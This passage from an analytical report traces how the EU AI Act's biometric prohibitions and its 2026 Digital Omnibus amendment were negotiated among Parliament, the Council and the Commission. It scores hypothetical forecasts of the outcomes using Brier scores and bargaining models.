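Some members also openly asked for more than they expected to get. One, quoted on Patrick Breyer's website, said that because the Council's position was so different, "we need to be very comprehensive in the ban we propose". This is direct evidence that at least part of the mandate was an opening bid, although other members clearly wanted the ban for its own sake.

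By the day of the vote, the Council's general approach, with its wide police exceptions, had been public for six months. Volpicelli reported that day that attachés from four major European countries considered a full ban "out of the question", and that the Commission would probably stick to its own proposal. He did not name the countries, but if they were among the five most populous member states, they could have blocked any deal with a full ban, because any four of those five together have more than the 35% of the EU's population needed for a blocking minority.

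Some evidence pointed the other way. EDRi noted that Germany and Austria had openly disagreed with the Council's position on biometric surveillance and that other countries were sceptical. But the two countries together have only about a fifth of the EU's population, so they would have needed more allies to stop the Council from insisting on exceptions.

An observer could therefore have concluded that a complete ban on live identification was unlikely to survive. The votes were less useful for predicting the other four practices, because governments can reject a clause that caused no fight in Parliament. The press reported no comparable campaign by the EPP against the bans on scraping, biometric categorisation or emotion recognition. The scraping ban survived almost unchanged, but much of the categorisation ban and all of the specific ban on emotion recognition ended up not applying to police.

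### What the governments insisted on

The best evidence about the Council's side became public only after the Act was law. Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann (2025), in *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*, used interviews and more than 100 documents from meetings of the member states' ambassadors. The table compares some of the demands they found with the adopted Act.

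| Demand | Who made it, and when | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude national security from the Act | France, 18 November 2022; eight other states later | Accepted |
| Let police search for people by signs of religion or political opinion in cases of extremism or terrorism | France, 24 November 2023 | Accepted through a general police exemption of uncertain scope |
| Keep the wider prohibitions, including the one on emotion recognition, from covering police | Denmark, the Netherlands, Portugal and Slovakia, 29 November 2023 | Accepted for emotion recognition |
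| Lengthen the list of crimes that justify live identification | France, Italy, Hungary and four others, late November 2023 | Mostly refused; the list has 16 offences |
| Exclude prisons and border areas | Greece, late November 2023 | Accepted in a recital |

France's ambassador said in 2022 that the exclusion of security and defence had to be maintained "at all costs". An unnamed source on Parliament's side told the journalists, "This battle was one of the toughest and we lost it." The documents are good evidence of what governments asked for but weaker evidence of how often they succeeded, because the article is about successful lobbying and may leave out demands that failed.

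Most of these demands would not have surprised anyone who had read the general approach, which already excluded national security and contained no ban on categorisation or emotion recognition. A forecaster would mainly have learned from the minutes which points the governments cared about most. Bargaining models require that information, but in June 2023 only fragments of it were public.

### From June to November

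On 21 September, three months into the trilogues, Benifei said the biggest unresolved points were biometric surveillance and generative AI's use of copyrighted works, according to the law firm Akin's note *Differing Views on Prohibiting Biometric Surveillance in the EU AI Act* (2023). In October, Tudorache listed the Council's law enforcement exemptions among three "major blocks", as Biometric Update's *AI Act exemptions, cut-outs and broad mandates top issues* reported.

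By November, press reports suggested that Parliament was softening its position. Citing TechCrunch, Biometric Update's *AI Act agreement held up by biometrics restrictions as debate deadline nears* reported that member states had rejected an outright ban, and that categorisation, emotion recognition and the registration of systems used by police and immigration officers were also unresolved. On 16 November, Euronews' opinion article *The EU wants to make facial recognition history* (2023) cited reports from Brussels that Parliament was considering "narrow" exceptions for live identification. If the reports were accurate, Parliament's negotiators had begun to give up the full ban at least three weeks before the deal.

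A second dispute nearly ended the talks that month. France and Germany resisted rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT, because they feared the rules would hurt their own AI companies. Spain, which held the Council presidency, mediated between them and Parliament.

This gave the negotiators an opportunity to trade. France wanted lighter rules for models and more freedom for police, while Parliament wanted the opposite on both. The final result resembles a trade, because Parliament secured binding obligations for the most powerful models and the governments got most of what they wanted on policing. However, none of the participants quoted in these accounts described one. The same result could have happened without a trade if each side held firm on what it cared about most and everyone wanted to finish before the June 2024 elections.

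### The last sessions

Official documents establish the dates, the votes and the texts of the deal. The only accounts of the negotiating sessions come from journalists and participants, who may have wanted to make their own side's result look good.

Shortly before the final round began on 6 December, Benifei said publicly that Parliament could allow some of the exceptions the Council wanted in return for independent supervision, "so that the state does not control itself". Baccini (2023), in *22 hours not enough*, reported these remarks and the session that followed. The session started at about 3:30 p.m. and stopped after 1:30 p.m. the next day, when negotiators had agreed in principle on foundation models but not on police use of AI.

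Baccini reported that Parliament's negotiators were under pressure to accept almost all of the Council's position, including letting police profile people by race, politics or religion where there was a link to a specific threat. The reported demand resembles the French document of 24 November, which makes his account more credible. The adopted exemption for police does not mention a specific threat, so it is looser on this point than the reported demand.

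An official who was present later told Maggiore and colleagues that the negotiators were exhausted and began discussing the prohibitions only at 6 a.m., after a night of talks. When talks resumed on 8 December, Parliament presented a list of demands on facial scanning, according to the business news site PYMNTS. The negotiators reached a deal late that day.

The same official said that Parliament's side had "achieved that every product would be authorised by an independent national authority". This overstates Parliament's gain on live identification, because the Commission and the Council had already accepted such approval. The claim is more accurate for after-the-fact identification, where the requirement came from Parliament.

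Anyone who forecast the details of the law from the first official summary of the deal would also have made mistakes. The European Parliament's announcement limited after-the-fact searches to people convicted or suspected of a serious crime, did not mention missing persons among the reasons for live identification, and referred only to judicial authorisation. By 13 February 2024, another Parliament release mentioned missing persons, administrative as well as judicial authorisation for live use, and a link to "a criminal offence" for after-the-fact searches, which is closer to the adopted Act. Either the first release simplified the deal or staff were still settling the wording.

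### The votes that accepted the deal

Parliament's committees approved the agreed text on 13 February 2024 by 71 votes to 8, with 7 abstentions. The plenary adopted it on 13 March by 523 to 46, with 49 abstentions. The Act received 24 more votes in favour than the mandate, even though it no longer contained the mandate's best-known prohibition.

Many supporters of the ban must have voted for the final Act, including its exceptions to the ban. Only 95 members opposed the Act or abstained, and another 87 did not vote, according to HowTheyVote.eu, an independent website that tracks votes in Parliament. Even if all 182 had been among the 335 who defended the ban in June, the other 153 defenders would have voted for the Act, ignoring the few seats that changed hands in between. Abir Al-Sahlani, a Swedish liberal, voted for the draft mandate in committee but against the final Act.

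### Predictions made at the time

Journalists, lawyers and campaigners wrote a great deal about the biometric bans between June and December 2023, but few made predictions specific enough to check. The clearest forecast came from the four attachés in Volpicelli's article, who correctly ruled out a full ban on facial recognition on the day Parliament voted for one. Their statement was also a negotiating position, and governments have reason to sound firmer than they are, so readers needed to consider whether those governments had the votes to block a deal. The attachés did not indicate which exceptions would survive.

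Volpicelli's own expectation that the Commission would stay close to its proposal was also reasonably accurate, since the final article on live identification keeps the Commission's structure.

Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice-president, came closest to describing the final rule. After the June vote she told the BBC that live facial recognition needed strict limits and should be used only in specific cases such as terrorism or missing children, according to Biometric Update's *EU Parliament approves AI Act amid heated biometrics debates*. The Act allows its use in both cases, and also in searches for suspects of listed crimes, which she did not mention in the reported remarks. But Vestager was saying what the law should contain, and she would probably have said the same if she had expected Parliament to win.

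Campaigners mostly predicted the law's effects rather than its final text. Breyer argued that the exceptions governments wanted would "effectively remove the ban", because police are always looking for somebody. This claim is about how police will use the law, so the adopted text cannot confirm or refute it. EDRi called the future of the biometric rules "deeply uncertain" and gave no probabilities. Akin's September note described the disagreement without predicting which side would win.

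Some predictions cannot be checked because the trilogues were closed to the public. After the June vote, the rapporteurs were confident that Parliament's internal split would not show in the negotiations. Parliament did give up the full ban, but governments would have resisted it just as much if the EPP had supported Parliament's position throughout, so it is unclear from the outcome whether the split mattered.

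Predictions about timing were more accurate. In June, the IAPP reported that Tudorache called the odds of finishing negotiations by the end of the year "very good", and they finished three weeks before that deadline. An Associated Press report from the same week predicted final approval by the end of the year, but the Council did not adopt the Act until May 2024. Biometric Update predicted that the Act would come into effect "sometime after 2025". This was wrong if it meant entry into force, which happened in August 2024, but right for the many obligations that applied later.

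One person, Kai Zenner, an adviser to the EPP member Axel Voss, gave a numerical estimate. IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure* reports him saying in mid-November that, if interviewed after the talks broke down the previous Friday, he would have put the chance of the Act passing at "maybe 0% or 10%". The negotiators reached a deal about three weeks later. Zenner was describing how the talks had looked at their worst, and estimating whether there would be a law at all, not what it would say about biometrics.

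## Scoring the forecasts on the biometric prohibitions

Few people made checkable predictions about the biometric bans in 2023, so this section scores forecasts that someone could have derived mechanically from the public texts. The scores are illustrative and don't come from a published study. They are for a hypothetical forecaster working on 15 June 2023, the day after Parliament's vote, with the Commission's proposal, the Council's general approach and Parliament's mandate.

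### Seven questions

The forecaster answers seven yes-or-no questions about what the final Act will prohibit. For real-time identification by police, "yes" means a ban with no exceptions, because all three texts restricted the practice in some way. For the other practices, a ban counts as "yes" even if it exempts some users or purposes.

| Does the text ban... | Commission and Council | Parliament | Adopted Act |
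|---|---|---|---|
| real-time identification by police, without exceptions | No | Yes | No |
| real-time identification by private users | No | Yes | No |
| after-the-fact identification | No | Yes | No |
| biometric categorisation by sensitive traits | No | Yes | Yes |
| untargeted scraping of facial images | No | Yes | Yes |
| emotion recognition at work and in education | No | Yes | Yes |
| emotion recognition in policing and border control | No | Yes | No |

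Predicting that Parliament's text will survive gets three of the seven questions right, and predicting that the Council's text will survive gets four. Predicting that the Commission's text will survive gives the same answers as the Council rule. The Parliament and Council scores must add up to seven, because the prediction is yes on every question under the Parliament rule and no under the Council rule. The test therefore measures only how often Parliament won a contested ban.

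### Why the confident forecasts lose

A forecaster who is certain that Parliament's text will survive gives every ban a 100% chance. The Brier score is an average in which each correct forecast counts as 0 and each mistake as 1, so four mistakes in seven give 0.57. A forecaster who is certain of the Council's text makes three mistakes and scores 0.43. Forecasting 50% every time requires no knowledge of the EU and scores 0.25, which is better than either.

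The 50% forecast scores better because the Brier score penalizes confident errors heavily. A forecaster who is always certain must be right more than three times in four to score below the 50% forecast's 0.25. On seven questions, that means at least six correct answers, since five would score 0.29.

Both rules score better if the forecaster is less sure of them. Giving the Council's answer a 60% chance each time scores 0.246. Studies of older laws suggest that a contested Parliament amendment survives in some form a little under half the time, and giving every ban a 45% chance scores 0.245. Giving every ban a 25% chance, the studies' figure for amendments that survive more or less as written, scores 0.28.

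A forecaster who gave all seven bans the same probability could score no better than 0.245. Getting that score required choosing 43%, the share of bans that survived (three of seven), which nobody could have known in advance. To do much better, a forecaster had to identify which bans were more likely to survive.

The scores also depend on how the questions are worded. The ban on categorisation exempts some police work. If that exemption made the answer "no", the Council rule would get five of seven questions right and score 0.29, while Parliament's would get two right and score 0.71. Splitting the emotion recognition questions into four, one each for work, education, policing and border control, changes much less, with Parliament's text right on four of nine questions and the Council's on five. In all these versions, both rules score worse than a forecast of 50% on every question.

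### A bargaining forecast for police identification

A scale can show how far the negotiators moved between a full ban and the Council's wide exceptions, which a yes-or-no question can't. The compromise model, which averages the institutions' positions weighted by power and salience, can forecast a point on such a scale. Here, 0 means that the Act adds nothing to existing law on real-time identification by police, and 100 means a ban with no exceptions.

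Parliament is at 100. The Commission, which proposed a ban with three exceptions, is at 20, and the Council is at 10 because it widened them. With the power shares from the record-keeping example (0.5 for the Council, 0.3 for Parliament and 0.2 for the Commission) and equal salience, the forecast is

0.2 × 20 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 100 = 39

The adopted text belongs at about 25. It is somewhat stricter than the Commission's proposal, mainly because it has a shorter list of offences, requires an offence to carry a maximum sentence of at least four years instead of three, and sets a 24-hour limit for emergency authorisations. Article 5, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also requires national authorities to report each year to the Commission on police use of these systems. But the adopted text is more permissive in that it lets police search for missing adults and act on a terrorist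 threat that is foreseeable but not yet present.

The model's error is 14 points, slightly better than the 17 to 27 that Golub reports as typical. Golub's figures come from scales on which the most extreme positions are at 0 and 100. Stretching the scale used here so that the Council is at 0 raises the error to 16 points.

Simpler forecasts did about as well or better. Predicting that the Commission's text would survive missed by 5 points, predicting the Council's text missed by 15, and the mean of the three positions, 43, missed by 18. Predicting Parliament's text missed by 75.

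The power shares are only one plausible set of weights. The table applies others to the same positions, including those Golub estimated from older laws under the same procedure and voting rule, and then changes the assumptions about Parliament.

| Assumption | Forecast | Distance from 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 39 | 14 |
| Formal voting power: Council 100, Parliament 45, Commission 0 | 38 | 13 |
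| Experts' scores: Council 100, Parliament 87, Commission 95 | 41 | 16 |
| Golub's weights within the experts' range: governments 365 in total, Parliament 100, Commission 50 | 28 | 3 |
| Golub's best-fitting weights: governments 348 in total, Parliament 29, Commission 10 | 17 | 8 |
| Original weights, Parliament's salience half that of the others | 28 | 3 |
| Original weights, Parliament at 67 instead of 100 | 29 | 4 |

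The last row uses the plenary's 335 to 235 vote for the full ban, which Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso reported. Most of the opponents wanted exceptions close to the Commission's, so they can be placed at 20, which puts the average member who voted at 67. A forecaster could have calculated this on 15 June, and it makes the forecast partly reflect how narrow the majority was. But the published tests treat Parliament as a single actor with one position, so they don't show whether the adjustment usually helps.

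The rows that come closest to the outcome all give Parliament less influence than the original weights do, but one law can't establish that Golub's weights within the experts' range are the right ones. Equal salience was a reasonable assumption in June 2023, since the prohibition was a priority for Parliament's negotiators as well as for the governments. The model would predict exactly 25 only if Parliament cared 38% as much as the other two institutions, and nothing known at the time suggested such a number.

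The forecast's error depends as much on how the positions are coded as on the weights. Someone who thinks the exceptions leave the ban mostly intact might place the Commission at 50, the Council at 40 and the adopted text at 55. The model would then forecast 60, an error of 5. Someone who agrees with Patrick Breyer that exceptions "effectively remove the ban" might place them at 8, 4 and 10, and the same model would forecast 34, an error of 24.

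Other bargaining models come closer with the original coding. If the Commission makes a single offer, it can get its own position of 20, because the Council at 10 likes 20 just as much as no new rule. This procedural forecast misses by 5 points. The Nash solution with quadratic losses is about 13 and misses by 12. The procedural forecast is sensitive to the Council's position. If the Council were at 5, it would accept nothing above 10, and the forecast would fall to 10.

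### Why 39 is not a 39% chance of a ban

The 39 is a predicted position on a scale of strictness, meaning that the law will probably contain a restriction somewhat tighter than the Commission's. It would still be 39 if a complete ban were impossible. The average can be 39 when the negotiators are certain to agree on a ban with moderate exceptions, or when they have a 39% chance of agreeing on a full ban and a 61% chance of agreeing on nothing.

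Turning the model's forecast into a probability requires knowing how far its past forecasts were from the outcomes. Golub found an average error of 27 points under codecision with qualified majority voting when he used formal weights. If outcomes followed a bell curve around the forecast of 39 with that average error, the law would have about a 5% chance of landing at 95 or above. The true figure may be higher, because disputes often end at one extreme. A count of outcomes on past issues with forecasts near 39 would show whether it is, but the published tests don't include one.

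The distinction is less sharp when a clause can only be in the law (100) or out of it (0). A forecast of 30 could then be read as a 30% chance, although the model's forecasts are not meant as probabilities. On all seven questions only Parliament wanted a "yes", so the model forecasts 30 every time, which gives a Brier score of 0.26.

The forecaster had no good measure of salience, meaning how much each side cared about an issue, and this is a larger problem than the choice of weights. With equal salience, the compromise model gives the same forecast for the ban on scraping, which survived almost word for word, and the ban on emotion recognition by police, which disappeared. The institutions took the same positions on both bans, so only a difference in salience could have produced different forecasts.

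### What would have improved the forecast

The Council's general approach was the most useful addition to Parliament's mandate. It gave a reason to doubt each of the seven bans. It classified remote identification, live or on recordings, as high-risk, along with emotion recognition by police and border authorities. The other practices carried at most a duty to inform people.

Parliament's ban failed in every case where the Council had classed the practice as high-risk and survived in all the others. A forecaster who followed this rule would have answered all seven questions correctly.

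The pattern is plausible because governments that had spent months agreeing conditions for a practice presumably expected someone to use it, so they would lose something if it were banned. They had put less work into practices that their text hardly mentioned. But nobody is known to have proposed the rule in June 2023, and a rule that gets all seven questions right is easier to find in hindsight than it looks.

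Another possible clue is whether a clause limits the police. Governments run police forces, and they had objected early to the AI Act's police rules. *Remote Biometric Identification and Emotion Recognition in the Context of Law Enforcement* (Papakonstantinou and Zarkadoulas, 2023) reports that some governments asked for a separate law on police AI at a meeting of justice and interior ministers in June 2021, which Zarkadoulas attended. Too few others supported the request, but it showed where resistance was likely two years before Parliament's vote. The rule would be that Parliament's bans survive unless they bind the police.

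A proper test must treat each practice separately for the two kinds of user, because three of the seven questions cover both. The table shows whether the adopted Act bans each practice for each group.

| Practice | Police and border authorities | Other users |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time identification | No, because of the exceptions | No |
| After-the-fact identification | No | No |
| Biometric categorisation | Probably not, but the exemption's scope is unclear | Yes |
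| Untargeted scraping | Yes | Yes |
| Emotion recognition | No | Yes, at work and in education |

The rule is right on seven of the ten entries, compared with six for the Council's text and four for Parliament's. A forecaster who always followed the rule with certainty would score 0.30, still worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% every time. If a court read the categorisation exemption narrowly, so that the ban applied to most police work, the rule would be right on six entries and the Council's and Parliament's texts on five each.

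The forecast does better for the police, where it misses only scraping, than for other users, where it misses both kinds of identification. Papakonstantinou and Zarkadoulas had already noticed that Article 5 of the Commission's proposal put no limits on live identification by private companies, and asked why the Commission seemed to trust companies more than the police. Neither the Commission's text nor the Council's supported a ban on private use, which was a reason not to assume that Parliament would win wherever the police were not involved.

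Existing data protection law doesn't explain the misses. The GDPR already restricted both scraping and private live identification, so governments would have given up little by banning either, yet the negotiators banned only scraping. Perhaps they thought the GDPR was enough for private live identification but wanted an extra rule for scraping. A forecaster could not have known in advance which practice would get the extra rule.

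### What the governments' negotiator proposed in November

The best forecast of the seven answers is in a restricted note that Spain sent to the member states' ambassadors on 24 November 2023 to prepare for the last trilogue. Spain, which was negotiating for the governments in the Council of the EU, mentioned the "very limited flexibilities of the Member States" on the prohibitions and proposed accepting only some of Parliament's additions: bans on scraping, on emotion recognition at work and in education, and on a very limited form of categorisation, together with a narrow ban on predicting whether an individual will commit a crime.

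The remaining practices, including after-the-fact identification, would be high-risk instead. For live identification by police, Spain proposed keeping a limited prohibition and adding safeguards, such as monitoring and some reporting at EU level. A forecaster who copied the note two weeks before the deal would have answered all seven questions correctly.

The note was much less reliable on wording. Its draft ban on categorisation covered political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, and sexual life or orientation, but allowed the practice where those characteristics were linked to a specific crime or threat. It also kept Parliament's exception for approved therapy. The adopted article adds race, drops the therapy exception and replaces the exception for links to a crime or threat with a broader exemption for police.

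Even on the seven answers, the note was only a proposal. Spain was still asking the governments whether they could accept the additional bans, and Parliament could also have refused. A sensible forecaster with access to the note would have given its answers high probabilities, perhaps 80% or 90%.

Official announcements from June to October revealed little about which bans were in danger. According to the same note, negotiators discussed the prohibitions at the fourth trilogue on 24 October without reaching any agreement.

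### One law, linked clauses and rules found afterwards

The negotiators settled these clauses together, so the seven answers are not independent evidence. Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions*, citing the news site Euractiv, reports that Parliament was seriously considering limited live identification by police in exchange for concessions elsewhere. In its note, Spain describes Parliament's fundamental rights impact assessment as closely linked to the prohibitions and the police exceptions, and says that some form of it was needed for an overall agreement. On another police-related clause, Spain suggests giving the Commission back a supervisory power "in exchange" for keeping the Council's wording.

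If Parliament accepted police exceptions partly in exchange for bans on scraping and on emotion recognition at work, its losses and gains have a common cause, and the seven questions might contain only two or three independent results. A one-answer difference between the Parliament rule and the Council rule would then be almost meaningless, and even a perfect score would be weak evidence that a rule works.

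Hindsight also affected the choice of questions. They concern the biometric bans that Parliament added or widened, so the Council's answer is always "no", and these bans are interesting partly because several of them are known to have failed. The coding of the adopted text on the 0 to 100 scale is open to a similar bias, because the coder already knows the forecast it will be compared with. In a cleaner test, one person would choose the questions before the trilogues, and another would code the final law without seeing any forecasts.

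The most serious danger is searching for rules after the outcome is known. Guessing by coin flip gives a 1 in 128 chance of getting all seven questions right, but someone who tries 50 unrelated rules, each no better than a coin, has about a one in three chance of finding at least one with a perfect score. The rule about the high-risk list and the rule about the police both came from comparing drafts with a final text that was already known. Both rules have plausible explanations, which offers some protection, but such explanations are easy to invent once the answer is known.

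Both rules give the wrong answer on predictive policing, which the same article covers but the seven questions leave out. According to the European Parliament's summary of its mandate, Parliament wanted to ban predictive policing, including systems based on profiling, location or past criminal behaviour. The Council had instead listed systems that assess a person's risk of offending as high-risk. The ban would also mainly affect the police, so both rules predict that it would fail. However, Article 5 of the adopted Act prohibits assessing the risk that a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. This ban is much narrower than Parliament's, but it counts as a "yes" by the standard used for the seven questions.

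## The 2026 amendment of the AI Act as a second test

The rules that fitted the biometric bans need a test on another law, and the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act, provides one. (An omnibus changes several laws, or many parts of one, at once.) The Commission proposed this bill on 19 November 2025, and it became law about eight months later.

### From proposal to law in eight months

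The Commission's main aim was to delay the rules for high-risk systems, most of which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The technical standards that companies were supposed to use to show compliance were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing from Parliament's research service, reports that the bill went to the internal market and civil liberties committees, which had also handled the original Act.

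The committee vote totals come from Agence Europe's *Report on revision of Artificial Intelligence Act largely adopted* and *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026). Parliament published the plenary totals. The Council of the EU gives the dates of its decisions but no vote counts.

| Date | Step | For | Against | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission publishes its proposal | – | – | – |
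| 13 March 2026 | The Council agrees its mandate | – | – | – |
| 18 March 2026 | Parliament's committees adopt their report | 101 | 9 | 8 |
| 26 March 2026 | The plenary adopts Parliament's mandate | 569 | 45 | 23 |
| 7 May 2026 | Negotiators reach a deal | – | – | – |
| 2 June 2026 | Parliament's committees approve the deal | 93 | 4 | 15 |
| 16 June 2026 | The plenary approves the deal | 423 | 57 | 174 |
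| 29 June 2026 | The Council adopts the law | – | – | – |

The committee vote predicted Parliament's mandate well. According to MLex's *EU lawmakers endorse position on AI Act changes, initiate negotiations* (2026), the plenary largely confirmed the committees' text, and the negotiators planned their first political meeting for the same day. They reached a deal 42 days later, compared with 177 days for the original Act.

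The last steps were formalities. On 13 May the Council's representative promised in a letter that the Council would approve Parliament's position if it matched the deal. A Council note of 22 June confirmed that it did and proposed adopting the law as an "A" item, which ministers normally approve without debate.

Support in the plenary fell from 89% of those voting in March to 65% in June, mostly because abstentions rose from 23 to 174. The totals don't show which groups abstained or why. The AI Act gained 24 votes between mandate and adoption in 2023 and 2024, whereas the Omnibus lost 146 even though its final text kept much more of its mandate. In neither case could a forecaster have predicted how much of the mandate would survive from the size of the March or June majority.

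Any check of what survived also has to compare the final law with Parliament's amendments of 26 March, not its resolution of 16 June 2026. The resolution states that its position replaces those amendments and corresponds to the final law, so using it as "Parliament's position" would make it look as if Parliament got everything it wanted.

### Six provisions compared

The best source for the comparison is the negotiators' four-column document of 8 May 2026, the day after the deal, a copy of which a Bavarian business association has put online. It sets out the Commission's proposal, the two mandates and the agreed text side by side. The last column in the table below comes from the law itself, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. "Sensitive data" means what EU law calls special categories of personal data, such as ethnicity, health, and biometric data used to identify someone. "AI literacy" means the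 knowledge staff need to use AI systems properly.

| Provision | Commission | Parliament | Council | Adopted law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the high-risk rules | When the Commission confirms that standards and guidance are ready, with final dates in December 2027 and August 2028 | Fixed: 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | Same as Parliament | Same as both mandates |
| "Nudifier" apps | No ban | Ban covering images and videos | Wider ban, including audio and child sexual abuse material | Council's ban, reworded |
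| Industrial products | No move | All 12 product laws in one list move largely outside the Act | No move | Only machinery moves, plus a new rule on overlaps |
| Relief for smaller firms | Extended to somewhat larger firms | Same | Same | Same |
| Sensitive data used to correct bias | Allowed where necessary | Where strictly necessary for high-risk systems, where necessary for others | Where strictly necessary for all | Same as the Council |
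| AI literacy of staff | Authorities encourage companies to act | Companies must act | Authorities encourage companies to act | Same as Parliament |

The dates for the high-risk rules in both mandates matched those in the final law exactly. The Commission had proposed a flexible start, which SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI* (2026) describes as a delay of up to 16 months. The rules would have applied six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that support was available. Parliament and the Council each replaced this mechanism with fixed dates, the latest it allowed. The later date, August 2028, is for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. A forecaster who had only the Commission's text would have known the latest possible dates but not that the condition would be dropped.

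The 2026 amendment bans nudifier apps, which produce realistic nude or sexual images of real people without their consent. The Commission's proposal did not mention these apps, so nobody could have predicted the ban from the documents of November 2025. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* links the ban to a scandal involving Grok, xAI's chatbot. By 26 March 2026 both mandates contained a ban, so its adoption was then close to certain.

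The negotiators deleted Parliament's version and followed the Council's, which also covered audio and child sexual abuse material. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. A provider breaks it by selling a system made to produce the prohibited material, or one that predictably produces it and lacks proper safeguards. A user breaks it only by using a system to make such material.

Both mandates required "effective" safety measures from providers whose systems could be misused in this way, but the law requires "reasonable and adequate" ones. A forecaster who relied on agreement between the mandates would have missed this change. The new standard is probably easier for companies to meet, because it takes account of what is feasible for a particular system, including an open-source one. Laloux and Delreux's edit counts had already suggested that negotiators sometimes change wording that both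 sides agree on.

None of the three drafts predicted the result for industrial products. The AI Act lists EU product laws in two sections. For products in Section A, such as toys, lifts, medical devices and machinery, the Act's high-risk requirements apply alongside the product law. For products in Section B, such as aircraft, most of the Act does not apply directly, and the EU has to write similar requirements into the product law instead. Parliament wanted to move all 12 Section A laws to Section B so that manufacturers would not face two sets of rules.

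The negotiators moved only machinery. The Commission must add AI requirements to the machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. For the other 11 laws, the negotiators added a mechanism that appears in neither mandate. The Commission must specify by August 2027 where a product law already protects people at least as well as the AI Act, so that it can limit the Act's overlapping requirements. KAN, a German body that represents workplace safety interests in standard-setting, describes the machinery change as a late amendment that was long contentious.

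The compromise model can be applied to this dispute by counting the laws each institution wanted to move. The Council and the Commission wanted to move none, and Parliament wanted to move 12. With the weights from the earlier examples (0.5 for the Council, 0.3 for Parliament and 0.2 for the Commission), the forecast is 3.6 laws. The outcome was one, so the model was off by 2.6. Predicting the Council's text would have been off by one, and predicting Parliament's by 11. On a scale from 0 to 100, the model's error is 22 points, about its average on older laws. The count understates what Parliament achieved if the Commission uses the new mechanism generously, which won't be clear until the Commission adopts the details.

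The Commission's proposal was enough to predict the final relief for smaller firms. Small and medium-sized companies already had lighter duties under the Act, and the Commission wanted to extend some of these lighter duties to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the official definition of small and medium-sized. Parliament and the Council accepted the new category and its definition without changes. Parliament added only a recital phrase that the extension should apply "where appropriate" and preserve the Act's level of protection, and the negotiators kept it.

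The law lets these firms use a simplified form for their technical documentation and lowers the ceiling on most fines, but not those for prohibited practices. Only small and medium-sized firms that are not tied to larger groups can use simplified quality management. These limits would have been harder to forecast than whether the relief would be extended at all.

The Council's mandate was the best predictor of the final rule on sensitive data. The 2024 Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary. The Commission wanted to relax this to "necessary" and extend the permission to other AI systems. The Council's and Parliament's mandates both restored "strictly necessary" for high-risk systems, but only the Council's also applied that standard to other systems. The final law uses the Council's standard and some of Parliament's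 surrounding structure.

EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) still lists this among the safeguards that the law weakens or complicates. That is consistent with the stricter wording having prevailed, because many more companies can now rely on the exception than under the 2024 Act.

On AI literacy, only Parliament's mandate matched the outcome. The 2024 Act obliged companies to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. The Commission and the Council both wanted to replace this duty with encouragement from the authorities. Parliament kept a duty on companies but weakened it, requiring them only to support staff in learning. The final law does the same, and neither text requires companies to guarantee a particular level of literacy. A forecaster who always favoured the Council, or who assumed that the Commission and the Council together would defeat Parliament, would have been wrong.

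### What happened to the biometric rules

The law adds two prohibitions to Article 5 and leaves the existing biometric bans unchanged, but it delays the requirements for biometric systems that the Act permits. Annex III lists remote identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition as high-risk uses, so these requirements now start on 2 December 2027. They include the duty of police to seek authorisation when they search recorded footage for a suspect.

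Both mandates contained the delay, so a forecaster could have predicted this consequence in March 2026, but only by connecting a changed date in one article with duties in others. EDRi notes that the negotiators kept the fundamental rights impact assessments despite pressure to weaken or remove them. Public bodies and some companies must carry out these assessments before using certain high-risk systems. The law lets them refer to parts of an existing data protection assessment instead of repeating it, and EDRi worries that some will examine only risks to personal data.

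The 2026 amendment does not really test the two rules from the previous section, which were that Parliament's bans fail where the Council has classed the practice as high-risk, and that they survive unless they bind the police. Both rules correctly predict that the nudifier ban would survive, but the Council wanted the ban too, so the two institutions did not disagree about it. The ban also puts few limits on police work, because the law lets authorities generate child sexual abuse material for criminal investigations where national law allows it.

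### Why this file was easier to forecast

The main reason is that the two 2026 mandates had so much in common. The 2023 mandates took opposite positions on all seven biometric questions. The March 2026 mandates had the same new dates, and both included a nudifier ban, relief for smaller firms, and a strict necessity requirement for sensitive data in high-risk systems. All four were kept in the final text. A forecast of 90% for each would have had a Brier score of 0.01, against 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.

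The disputed points were no easier to forecast than before. Where the mandates conflicted, Parliament won on AI literacy, the Council won on sensitive data in systems that are not high-risk, and the negotiators compromised on industrial products. If the scope of the nudifier ban counts as a fourth dispute, the Council won that too. Parliament's wording survived in one of three or four cases, close to the rates in studies of older laws. The sample is tiny and covers provisions that were prominent in summaries of the finished law, so it can't confirm those rates. It does suggest that a forecaster should first sort a bill's provisions into agreed and disputed ones, and be confident only about the agreed ones.

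The Commission's text did worse than either mandate, fully matching the outcome only on relief for smaller firms. On biometric rules, its text for the original Act had yielded the same answers as the Council's and had come closest on live identification by police. The difference is plausible because a proposal to loosen rules gives both legislators something to restore. For instance, the negotiators also reinstated a duty to register systems that their providers consider exempt from the high-risk rules, according to the Council's summary of the deal.

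The deadline also mattered, because without an agreement the high-risk rules would have applied from 2 August 2026, before companies had the standards they needed. Both institutions had voted to avoid this outcome, which was the reference point in the bargaining models, so neither could easily threaten to let the bill fail. The Cyprus presidency of the Council said it had worked "with urgency", according to its press release, reprinted by EACCNY as *Council Agrees Position to Streamline Rules on Artificial Intelligence*. The Official Journal published the law on 24 July, which ComplexDiscovery's *EU Rewrites the AI Act's Clock and Bans Nudification Tools* (2026) notes was nine days before the deadline.

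A deadline is better evidence of whether and when a law will pass than of what its disputed clauses will contain. A legal briefing published on Mondaq reports that negotiators expected a deal in late April but missed that date because they disagreed about the list of product laws. The deadline pressure made a compromise likely, but they settled in early May on a text that nobody had proposed in March.

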